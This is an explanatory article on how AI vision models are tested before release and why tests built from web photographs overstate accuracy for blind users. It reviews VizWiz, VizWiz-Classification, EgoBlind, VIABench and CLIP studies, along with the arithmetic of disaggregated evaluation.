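# Testing AI systems on the users who produce unusual inputs: lessons from photographs taken by blind people

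## How AI systems are tested before release, and where the user enters the test

Before an AI system is released to the public, its developers or outside testers give it a set of inputs, grade its outputs and report a score. A test of this kind, whether of abilities or safety, is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The people whose inputs, real or imitated, make up the test are its evaluation population. When they differ from the people who later use the system, a good average score can hide regular failures for some users. Photographs taken by blind people are the best-documented case.

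*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of photographs and spoken questions that blind people had sent through a phone app. In one example, a blind person photographed some pills and asked, "What type of pills are these?" Sighted crowd workers agreed on the answer "unsuitable image", which they had been instructed to give when a picture was too poor to answer from. The question is therefore unanswerable, meaning that nobody can answer it from the image supplied. An AI system should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the image does not allow an answer. If it names a drug anyway, the name is a hallucination, which is content that a model states as fact although its input does not support it.

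The usual test, built from web photographs, contains no such case. People looked at those photographs before choosing to upload them, so most blurred ones were left out. Gurari and colleagues point out that the makers of earlier question-answering datasets also generally assumed that the image contained the answer. A system could get full marks on such a test and still name a drug whenever it is given a blurred photograph.

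### What a benchmark score claims

Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as read a label or solve an equation. Safety tests measure whether it produces harmful output or helps someone do harm. Both often use benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. For example, in the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer. A benchmark's construct validity is how far its score supports a claim about the phenomenon.

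A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. For a VLM, the phenomenon might be "answers questions about photographs", which does not specify whose photographs.

In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. People who quote a score usually want generalized accuracy. But "similar" means similar to whatever the test's makers collected. If they collected web photographs, the wider universe is web photographs, and the confidence interval around the score covers only the random error from sampling that universe. A narrow interval is not evidence of how well the system performs on photographs from outside it.

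Test makers often use whatever data is readily available. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it does not show how photographic tests compare. Safety benchmarks can also leave out real-world use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises one of them, AIR 2024, for testing models in isolation, one prompt at a time, without examining how safety depends on the users and the setting.

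According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), people often treat benchmark scores as compact summaries of capability and safety, and the scores shape decisions about adoption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that capability evaluations are almost ubiquitous but vary greatly in rigour, and that inferring real-world behaviour from laboratory results is persistently difficult. As a modest remedy, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that benchmark authors state the intended population and the decision the score will serve before interpreting a difference between scores.

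### How inputs in use come to differ from inputs in the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. It takes several forms, which need different fixes.

Sometimes only the inputs change between testing and use, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a test photograph shows a soup can upright, centred and in focus, while a user's photograph shows it sideways, half out of the frame and blurred. The right answer is still "tomato soup", and a sighted person might well work it out, but the user's photograph is harder for the model.

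The mix of groups can also change while each group's inputs stay the same. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as regions, hospitals or users, with one set of weights in training and another in testing. They call a change in the weights alone subpopulation shift. One of their datasets asks a model to recognise land use in satellite photographs, and the model they report was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. A test made up mostly of images from the Americas would therefore overstate the model's accuracy for a relief agency working in Africa.

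The hardest change to notice is one in the relation between an input and its right answer. If the makers of a dataset assume that every question has an answer, annotators shown a blurred photograph of a medicine label give their best guess, and the scoring rewards a model that makes the same guess. For a blind person about to swallow the medicine, the right answer for the same photograph is that the label cannot be read. Gurari and colleagues told their annotators that blind people had taken the pictures and gave them two ways to mark a question as unanswerable, which changed what counted as correct. They also found that only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in their data were among the 3,000 most common in VQA 2.0, a standard dataset of the time. That figure does not measure the change in right answers alone, because blind people also photograph different things and ask different questions.

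An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the system was trained or tested on, so the label depends on the dataset as much as on the picture. An "unusual input" is likewise one that is rare in the training or test data, even if it is ordinary for the person who sends it. An example is a photograph with a finger over the lens.

### How an average hides a group, in arithmetic

Divide the users of a system into groups. Let w_g be the share of all inputs in use that come from group g, and a_g the system's accuracy on that group's inputs. The overall accuracy is the weighted sum

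A = Σ w_g × a_g

A system can do very badly on a group with a small weight without much effect on the overall score, A. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the extreme case of a test with 100 items, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets the 90 right and the 10 wrong scores 90%, although its accuracy for the smaller group is zero. They recommend disaggregated results, meaning a separate score for each group. Most of the well-known tests of this kind examined products already on sale, but developers can run them before release to decide whether a system is ready.

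The same formula shows where a test goes wrong. Suppose the test gives group g a weight v_g in place of its true weight w_g. Add and subtract Σ w_g × a_g(test), and the gap between accuracy in use and accuracy in the test falls into two parts:

A(use) − A(test) = Σ (w_g − v_g) × a_g(test) + Σ w_g × (a_g(use) − a_g(test))

The first sum is the error from testing the wrong mix of people, and the second is the error from testing a group on inputs unlike those its members send. Demographers have split gaps this way since Evelyn Kitagawa's work in 1955. Economists use a version, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects it to the study of machine-learning performance.

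A hypothetical test might represent blind photographers with clean photographs that software had blurred slightly, instead of photographs they had taken.

| Group | Share of test | Share of use | Accuracy in test | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted photographers | 98% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Blind photographers | 2% | 10% | 90% | 65% |

The test score is 94.9% and accuracy in use is 92.0%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The wrong mix accounts for 0.4 points of the drop and the unrealistic inputs account for 2.5, so a tester who corrected the weights but kept the same pictures would close very little of the gap.

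The split depends on the order of the corrections. If the tester first puts realistic photographs into the test and then corrects the weights, the inputs account for only 0.5 points and the weights for 2.4. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on the practical question. The order used in the formula above suits a tester who already has a dataset and wants to know whether reweighting it would be enough.

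In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models on product photographs taken by blind people. The best model, GPT-4.1, was right on 98% of the unflawed pictures and 75% of the flawed ones. A test could therefore include blind photographers in the right proportion and still greatly overstate the model's accuracy by keeping only their unflawed pictures.

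A fall in a group's accuracy can itself have several causes, which the second sum lumps together. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate them by working with individual inputs in place of groups. Write P for the training data, Q for the data in use, and S for a set of inputs common to both. R_P(x) is the expected error on input x under the training data's relation between input and answer, and R_Q(x) is the same under the relation in use. With E for the average over a set, the rise in error is

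[E_S(R_P) − E_P(R_P)] + E_S(R_Q − R_P) + [E_Q(R_Q) − E_S(R_Q)]

The first term grows when users send more of the inputs that were already hard in training, such as photographs from dim kitchens. Giving those examples more weight in retraining may be enough. The middle term compares the same inputs under the two relations between input and right answer, so it grows when the right answers for some pictures have changed. The repair may be new labels or extra information about each input. The last term covers inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the repair is usually to collect examples of them. In the paper's example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland, and the nine-point drop alone is not enough to determine which repair is needed.

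### Why a very small group needs its own result

Correcting the weights does least for the people most likely to be missing from the test. If a group sends 1% of all inputs, giving it its proper 1% of the test can move the average by at most one percentage point, even if the system fails on every one of those inputs. A change that small would affect few release decisions. If the test contains nothing from the group, a_g(test) is undefined and cannot be reweighted.

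Ordinary statistical practice tends to make this worse. Analysts often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper's method borrows information across groups and gives usable estimates for some with fewer than 25 observations. This helps a good deal, but the method still needs data that resemble what the group sends. Software for finding badly served groups can also miss those absent from the original data. The tool in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) requires its user to set a minimum group size in advance, as a share of both the original data and the new data, and a group absent from the original data falls below any such minimum.

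Testers can decide in advance that a group of users matters, collect inputs from that group on purpose, and report its accuracy separately so that the overall average doesn't hide it.

### Why blind photographers are an instructive case

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have no sight, or sight loss that glasses do not correct. They often cannot check the picture they are taking, so the photographs they send differ from those in the test. The blur and missed labels result from the user's situation and are not random noise, so they will keep appearing for as long as blind people use cameras. Garg and colleagues observe that researchers have often treated such pictures as edge cases or left them out of the analysis, although they are a significant portion of the photographs blind people take.

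Recognition errors can be hard for blind and low-vision users to catch. For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent 12 blind and low-vision participants a phone with a recognition app and 15 household products, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and asked them to say when the app was wrong. On average, participants caught about half of the errors. When they repeated the task, they decided faster, but the share of errors they caught did not change significantly. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that when blind and low-vision participants believed a recognizer's output, they were almost as certain of wrong outputs as of correct ones.

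Results were similar over longer use in daily life. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 blind and low-vision people who spent two weeks using an app that ran on GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. The app answered 22.2% of their requests incorrectly and abstained on 10.8%, but participants still rated it 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Nobody would catch some of the errors by ear, such as a dose of 200mg instead of 100mg.

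Many of Hong and Kacorri's participants checked results against context, remaining vision, repeated attempts or a second app, and a participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would not fully trust an AI with medicine. But the same study found that when a low-stakes answer was wrong, people often blamed their own aim or lighting rather than the model. They had no way to tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction. These studies are small, and all of Gonzalez Penuela's participants were experienced users of such apps, so beginners may fare differently. Users who do not notice an error, or who blame themselves for it, will not report it, so a developer who relies on complaints after release will hear about only some of the failures that the test missed.

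## What tests on blind people's photographs have shown since 2018

The photographs in VizWiz came from a phone app of the same name, which became available for iPhone and Android in May 2011. A blind person took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it and sent both. The answer came from paid crowd workers, from image-recognition software, or from people the user could reach through Facebook, Twitter or email. Over four years, 11,045 people sent 72,205 questions.

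Users agreed to share 48,169 of the questions anonymously. Gurari and colleagues removed some of these to protect privacy and others because the recording contained no usable question, and in 2018 they published a dataset of 31,173. They paid crowd workers to write ten new answers to each question. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image".

The questions differ from those in earlier tests as much as the pictures do. The most common is "What is this?", and some recordings miss the start of the question, as in "oven set to thanks?". Gurari and colleagues compared VizWiz with 14 earlier question-answering datasets, whose images came from existing collections or computer graphics and whose questions came from crowd workers, research staff or software. VizWiz was the first such dataset in which the person asking had taken the picture and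 wanted to know the answer.

### How the models of 2018 scored

Gurari and colleagues used the standard accuracy measure for visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture. In simplified form, a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten crowd workers gave the same answer, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did. People do not reach 100% because one person writes "coke" where another writes "soda". They got 75% when Gurari and colleagues scored each crowd answer against the other nine.

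The three models tested had been trained on VQA 2.0, a dataset of web photographs with typed questions. Without further training, the models scored between 13.4% and 14.5% on VizWiz. After further training on 20,000 VizWiz questions, they scored between 46.6% and 47.5%, and versions trained on VizWiz alone did about as well.

The first result reflects the models' limited choice of answers as well as bad photographs. The models had to choose from the 3,000 most common answers in VQA 2.0, and most of the answers common in VizWiz were not on that list. A model might have recognised a packet of butternut squash and still had no way to name it. Gurari and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to this mismatch. Today's vision-language models write free text, so they do not have this limitation.

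Training raised the best model's accuracy from 13% to 47%, but about 25 of those 34 percentage points came from learning when to answer "unanswerable". This estimate weights the change on each group of questions by the group's share of the test. By the count used for scoring, 34.6% of the test questions had "unanswerable" as their answer, and on those the model went from 6.0% to 77.6%. On the large remaining group, which leaves out yes/no and number questions, it went only from 14.3% to 29.4%. Recognizing unanswerable questions is useful, but a reader who saw only the overall jump would probably imagine a model that had become much better at reading labels.

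Gurari and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which models trained or retrained on VizWiz scored between 21.8% and 31.8% on VQA 2.0. The paper does not give the original models' scores on VQA 2.0, so it does not show how far their scores fell when they were tested on blind people's pictures. But the poor results in both directions suggest that the two datasets differ in more than difficulty.

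### The question-answering challenge from 2018 to 2026

The dataset became the basis of a public competition at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. The workshop began with a question-answering challenge, according to RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*. By 2022 the organisers had added others, and 72 teams took part in that year's three challenges, as Gurari (2022) reports in *VIZWIZ GRAND CHALLENGE WORKSHOP AT CVPR 2022*. Gurari and colleagues scheduled another workshop for June 2026, on images and videos taken by blind people.

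Scores since 2018 cannot be compared directly, because different groups used different parts of the data. *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz 2022 (test-std)*, a page from the leaderboard aggregator Wizwand, lists a score of 60.15% in June 2022 for an ensemble built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. That entry may not have won the challenge. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)* lists February 2026 scores for several open models on a reduced validation set, including 53.7% for Qwen2.5-VL.

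*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent comparison. The researchers surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, of whom 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Inaccurate answers were a major complaint, and respondents often said they had no good way to check them. The researchers then tested twelve open models on five tasks: describing images, answering questions about them, reading Braille, recognising objects in video and answering questions about video. They ran the VizWiz question-answering test on nine of the models.

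| Date | System | Part of the VizWiz data | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best model as supplied | Test set | 14.5% | Gurari and colleagues |
| 2018 | Best model after training on VizWiz | Test set | 47.5% | Gurari and colleagues |
| June 2022 | CLIP ensemble | 2022 test set | 60.15% | Wizwand |
| 2025 | PaliGemma, trained partly on VizWiz | Validation set | 75.6% | Karamolegkou and colleagues |
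| 2025 | InternVL2.5, best of the seven models below the top two | Validation set | 65.1% | Karamolegkou and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL | Reduced validation set | 53.7% | Wizwand |

Accuracy has clearly risen since 2018, but differences of ten points between rows mean little. InternVL2.5 scored 65.1% in 2025, while its successor, InternVL3, appears in the 2026 listing at 47.0%. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions and the wording of the instructions.

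The table does not list each year's winner and includes no closed commercial models, so it gives no direct evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. It is unclear whether leading developers still test their models on VizWiz before release, since the recent scores come from an academic group and an aggregator.

PaliGemma's 75.6% and the human score of 75% come from different parts of the data, so they don't show that the model has overtaken people. A model can also raise its score on this measure by learning the wording that crowd workers prefer. PaliGemma had the chance to do so. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that the two highest scorers, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6 (72.2%), were both trained on VizWiz question-answering data. The other seven models scored between 40.2% and 65.1%.

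The two models' scores describe systems trained on this kind of picture and question, so a tester who wants to know how an ordinary model will perform for blind users should give more weight to the lower range. Training on the examples set aside for that purpose is legitimate. A common objection to old public tests is that they may have leaked into the training data, but nothing in the study shows that the two models had seen the validation questions.

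Karamolegkou and colleagues also translated 500 of the questions into 34 languages. PaliGemma fell from 75.6% to 16.9% and MiniCPM-V-2.6 from 72.2% to 30.7%, while Qwen2-VL fell only from 61.9% to 44.9%. These falls don't prove memorisation, because the two models with the largest falls often answered in English whatever the language of the question, which would lower their scores anyway. They do show that a high score on the original test may not carry over to other languages.

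Their captioning test gave a similar result. On the original VizWiz photographs, all nine models scored similarly, between 70.9 and 81.0 on an automatic measure of caption quality. But on 324 pictures with culturally specific content, such as a South Korean coin, five models stayed within four points of their original scores and three lost 20 points or more. PaliGemma scored highest on the original set and fell the furthest, from 81.0 to 55.0.

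### Sorting the photographs into ImageNet categories

Question answering mixes several skills, and a wrong answer may come from a misheard question or an odd choice of words. Image classification is a simpler task, in which the model picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, on which the best models are right more than 85% of the time.

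*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People for Testing* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a version of this test built from blind people's photographs. The researchers started with 39,189 pictures that blind people had sent to remote helpers. Each already had five captions, which the researchers searched for the names of ImageNet categories, keeping 15,567 candidates. Three crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then marked which objects each picture contained, and a label counted if two of them agreed. The final set has 8,900 images in 200 categories. Many images contain more than one labelled object, and a model is scored as correct if it names any of them.

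Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 models, none of which had trained on the new dataset. Every model did worse than on ImageNet, by between 15.7 and 42.3 percentage points. The five best were these:

| Model | ImageNet | Blind people's photographs, all | Marked clean | Marked flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO | 87.0% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 53.5% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| ViT-large | 87.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 46.8% |
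| ResNeXt101 | 84.2% | 51.7% | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| ViT-base | 86.0% | 51.6% | 54.9% | 44.6% |

VOLO and ViT-large score about the same on ImageNet, but their scores on blind people's photographs differ by almost four points.

Even on the clean photographs, the 100 models' accuracy was 12.6 to 38.1 points lower than on ImageNet. VOLO's accuracy fell 27.3 points from ImageNet to the clean photographs and another 7.9 points from the clean photographs to the flawed ones. Most of its loss was therefore already present in photographs without blur or bad framing.

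The "clean" and "flawed" groups overlap, because a picture counted as clean if at least two of five workers marked it as free of flaws, and as flawed if at least two marked the same flaw. Of the 7,147 pictures with quality labels, 3,949 count as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 must be in both groups. That is about half of the clean pictures. The flaws may well reduce performance by more than 7.9 points, and may also cause some of the loss on "clean" pictures.

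Even so, flaws in the photographs are unlikely to explain everything. Blind people's photographs of the same kind of object also vary more than ImageNet's do, at least in the 73 categories that ImageNet shares with this dataset and two others. The uneven mix of objects seems to matter less. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari split the categories into rare, common and frequent ones and found that accuracy on rare and common objects was similar to accuracy on the whole dataset, and was higher only on frequent objects.

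The average loss relative to clean photographs was 5.3 points for dark pictures, 6.0 for blurred ones, 7.5 for bad framing, 11.1 for overexposure, 14.6 for rotation and 17.5 for an obstructed view. The figures for dark, overexposed and obstructed pictures come from 287, 320 and 169 images respectively, so their order could easily change with more data. Those for blur, framing and rotation each come from more than a thousand images.

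### Effective robustness

A model that does well on ImageNet usually does better on other photographs too, simply because it is a better model. To find out whether a training method helps with unfamiliar photographs in particular, a tester has to allow for this. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on the new photographs and drew the straight line that best fitted the points. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the line:

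effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy that the line predicts from the ImageNet score

Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 86% on ImageNet will score 50% on blind people's photographs. If the model scores 54% on those photographs, its effective robustness is four points. A model that only matches the line's prediction has an effective robustness of zero, whatever its ImageNet score.

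Of the 100 models, 30 had ordinary training on ImageNet, 60 had extra training meant to make them robust, for example on deliberately altered pictures, and ten were trained on much larger datasets. On these photographs, average effective robustness was −1.3 points for the ordinary models, close to zero (0.1) for those with robustness training, and 3.7 for those trained on more data.

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that developers had fitted the robustness methods too closely to synthetic corruptions, flaws such as blur that software adds to clean images. They say less about why more data helped. A plausible reason is that larger collections contain more kinds of object, setting and camera angle, so fewer of the new photographs are unfamiliar.

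If that is right, the benefit should appear when a model moves from web photographs to blind people's photographs in general, but not when it moves from clean photographs to flawed ones. Consistent with this, the models with more data had an effective robustness of only 0.1 points when Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari fitted a new line to predict accuracy on the flawed photographs from accuracy on the clean ones. More data seems to have helped the models with the scenes blind people photograph, but not with blur.

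The effect is also modest, at 3.7 points against an average gap of about 36, and it comes from only ten models. The finding about data is true of the groups on average but not of every model in them. VOLO, the best model of all, scored above the line without additional training data, and Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari point to its different architecture. ViT-large was also above the line and has almost the same ImageNet score as VOLO, but VOLO did better on the new photographs.

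### Are the photographs too old?

The VizWiz photographs come from phones of the early 2010s. Phone cameras now focus faster and work better in poor light, so the tests may measure a problem that phone makers have already fixed.

Newer phone cameras have probably fixed at most some of the flaws in blind people's photographs. Of the 7,147 labelled pictures in VizWiz-Classification, 3,755 are badly framed and 1,112 are rotated. A better sensor does not fix either flaw, because both depend on how the person points the phone. Only 287 pictures are too dark. Blur, which affects 2,528, is the main flaw that newer cameras might have reduced, although an object held too close to the lens will still be out of focus.

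Newer recordings are better evidence. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared video filmed by blind people with video filmed by sighted people. The blind people's footage had higher resolution, probably because it came from people who publish videos online, but it was more often off-centre, out of focus, tilted, badly lit or partly blocked. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied still got more than a fifth of its users' requests wrong.

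None of this shows how much lower the error rate would be with a modern phone. Measuring that would require blind people to photograph the same objects with old and new phones. Until that is done, the VizWiz percentages are best treated as evidence of which problems occur, not as estimates of how often they occur today.

### Video filmed by blind people

Photographs are a poor test of an assistant that interprets live video from a phone or a pair of glasses while its user walks, so Xiao and colleagues built EgoBlind from videos. They took 478 long videos that blind and visually impaired people had published on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok, and cut them into 1,329 clips averaging 40 seconds. The clips show people cooking, shopping, travelling and meeting friends. The dataset has 5,311 questions about the clips, such as "Is it safe to cross the street now?", and a model may use only the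 video that comes before each question.

The footage is authentic, but most of the questions did not come from the people in the videos, who asked only 541. GPT-4o drafted most of the rest while acting as a blind user, and 63 sighted volunteers removed the poor ones. People edited more than 80% of those that remained. Then 111 blind volunteers rated how likely a blind person would be to ask the questions in a sample of about 30%, and added about 300 questions of their own.

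Xiao and colleagues tested 16 models, which scored between 32.9% and 59.3%. GPT-4o scored highest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 56.0% and the open model InternVL2.5-26B at 55.0%. Three university students who had not worked on the dataset scored 87.4%. On safety warnings, where an error could injure someone, the students scored 91.9%, the best model 65.8% and GPT-4o 58.8%. On using tools and appliances, though, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72.5%, slightly above the students' 70.4%.

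Some failures came from misunderstanding what the person needed. In one clip, a user already standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest bridge. None of the models mentioned that the user was already on one. Some answered that they did not know, and others gave directions such as "walk straight".

Xiao and colleagues tested three models on EgoBlind because they led on VizWiz, but these scored only 38.1%, 39.1% and 48.2%. Doing well on blind people's photographs evidently did not guarantee doing well on their videos. GPT-4o's score fell by just 1.1 points when it received only the single frame showing at the moment of the question, so the moving picture itself was not the main difficulty.

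The scoring has a weakness because GPT-4o, the winning model, had drafted many of the questions, and a related model, GPT-4o mini, checked whether each answer matched the reference answers. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until its agreement with human reviewers reached 0.88. That agreement is reassuring about the 28-point gap between GPT-4o and the students, but much less so about GPT-4o's three-point lead over Gemini.

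Li, Liang and colleagues published a revised version of the dataset in *PAVE* (November 2026). They rewrote the reference answers to include what a blind person needs for the task, such as which side a door handle is on. Without special training, twelve open models scored between 27.8% and 54.4% on the revised test. The best model trained on the revised data scored 67.0%. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4o's 59.3% or the students' 87.4% because the reference answers changed, and Li and colleagues tested no closed frontier model.

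Three of the trained models were also tested on the questions without the video, a check that more benchmarks should include. They still got 27% to 31% right, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer or an obvious guess. A score of 54% is therefore well under half of the way from guessing to 100%.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

EgoBlind tests only how systems respond after a user asks something, but a blind person walking towards a parked scooter may not know there is anything to ask about. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added this case in July 2026. It has 530 videos from visually impaired people, about 44 hours in all, and 231 that sighted annotators filmed while imitating blind users.

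It has three tasks. In the first, the model must give an unprompted warning or useful cue, for example about stairs, a crossing or a hand over the camera. The warning counts only if it comes within a time window that annotators marked. In the second, the model answers a question about the scene. In the third, the model guides the user step by step in a conversation, perhaps to find an object. All of the imitated videos belong to this third task.

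GPT-5 did best, with 28.8 out of 100 overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 27.1 and GPT-4o with 25.2. Its scores varied widely by task, from 62.9 on questions and 51.7 on guidance to 21.9 on unprompted warnings. The simple average of these three scores is 45.5, so warnings evidently carry most of the weight in the overall score. That makes the overall score of little use to a developer whose app only answers questions.

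These numbers are average grades for how closely an answer matches the reference, so they cannot be compared with EgoBlind's percentages of correct answers. GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own. The main results include no human score, so it is hard to know how much of the missing 37 points on questions comes from model errors and how much from strict or arbitrary grading. The closed models were also at a disadvantage on the warnings task, because Liu and colleagues could show them only one frame at a time, while the open models received the sequence.

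In one example, a blind user asks how much time is left on a washing machine, but the display is too far away to read. The reference answer is to move the camera closer, and GPT-5 gave directions for doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that 25 minutes remained, and two open models replied that the time was visible on the machine. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *VisAssist*, a third video benchmark, that models hallucinated because they could not tell missing information from a badly captured picture.

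A warning must be timely as well as accurate. Liu and colleagues define the zone for most alerts as the 1.5 to 2 metres in front of the user. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the open models, needed about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames on the hardware they used. A person walking at one metre per second would reach an obstacle in that zone before the warning came.

### Will larger models close the gap unaided?

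Better general models have helped. On VIABench's questions, GPT-5 scored 62.9 and GPT-4o, about a year older, scored 56.6. Scores also rose with size in the open InternVL3.5 family, from 25.0 with one billion parameters to 31.1 with four billion and 39.5 with eight billion. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the best scores today are probably higher than any in these papers.

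Larger models do not reliably score higher, however. The 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 beat the eight-billion version by only 1.5 points on EgoBlind, and scored more than four points lower on Li and colleagues' revision. Training on suitable data helped more, raising the smaller model's score from 54.4% to 67.0% on the revised test and from 46.5% to 75.1% on the safety questions. Part of that gain may come from learning the style of the rewritten answers, since the same process produced the reference answers for both training and testing.

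Scores on blind people's pictures can rise without the gap closing, because scores on everyone else's pictures rise too. To measure the gap, a test needs comparable pictures of both kinds. The video benchmarks have no matching set filmed by sighted people, so they cannot show whether the gap is shrinking. The product photographs of Garg and colleagues allow a comparison between good and flawed pictures, and even the best model did far worse on the flawed ones.

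## Why the models fail on these photographs

Suppose a blind person photographs two white canes in a dim hallway and asks an app which one is aluminium. If the app gets it wrong, the model's training data may have included too few canes, the picture may be too dark, or the model may handle words for materials poorly. A developer needs to know the cause, because adding more pictures of canes to the training data will not fix errors caused by poor lighting.

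The direct way to find out why a model fails is to change one thing at a time. A tester can photograph the same cane in good light and bad, swap it for an umbrella in the same light, or keep the picture and reword the question. Researchers who use photographs that people sent years ago can't retake them, so they have to compare groups of pictures that differ mainly in one respect, or estimate the effect of each feature statistically.

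### Logistic regression and odds

The usual statistical method is logistic regression. For each photograph, the researcher records whether the model was right and whether the picture has each feature of interest, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Software then finds the weights that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. With three flaws, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × blur + b₂ × framing + b₃ × rotation

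Here p is the chance of a right answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds, the expected number of right answers for each wrong one. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. The constant a sets the odds for a photograph with none of the flaws. Blur multiplies those odds by e^b₁, where e is about 2.718, so a negative weight b₁ lowers them.

The same change in the odds of a correct answer can change accuracy by different amounts. Halving odds of 9 to 1 gives 4.5 to 1, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 82%, a drop of eight points. Halving odds of 1 to 1 lowers accuracy from 50% to 33%, a drop of 17 points.

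Each weight is based on comparing photographs that are alike in the other recorded features. The method cannot account for unrecorded features, such as the size of the print on a label.

### Objects that training captions rarely mention

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues looked at all three causes in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2024. They tested 25 versions of CLIP, which turns a picture and each candidate label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. The pictures came from two sets of web photographs and two sets made by blind and low-vision people, VizWiz-Classification and ORBIT. ORBIT contains 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects, filmed by 67 people.

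On average, the 25 versions were 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the images from blind and low-vision people. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the largest version, trained on two billion captioned pictures, to 22.8 points for a small version trained on 14 million. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Eight of the 25 versions had trained on fewer than 100 million examples, so the average covers a mix of models and doesn't describe any single product. The four sets also show different objects, so the 15-point gap reflects both what people photographed and how well they photographed it.

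To isolate the effect of object type, Massiceti and colleagues used only images from ORBIT and compared ordinary objects, such as keys, with "disability objects", such as guide canes, Braille displays and dog leads. In each trial, CLIP had to pick the right label from 20.

| Kind of object | Filmed alone | Filmed among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
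| Disability objects that only blind and low-vision people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

For objects filmed alone, the gaps in the table are 17.1 and 22.4 points. The paper's text gives them as 21.1 and 25.3, but those figures match the averages over both columns. The object lists are also a little rough. "Dog poo" is on the list of things that only blind and low-vision people use, and at least one white cane is on the ordinary list. A few such errors among hundreds of objects would hardly change the result.

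Poor photography does not explain these gaps. In videos that showed an object by itself, disability objects were less often badly framed than ordinary ones (43.8% of frames versus 60.7%) and less often shown from an awkward angle (5.2% versus 16.5%). When Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to control for image flaws, CLIP was still 29 points less accurate on the objects that only blind and low-vision people use. Most flaws reduced accuracy about as much for these objects as for ordinary ones.

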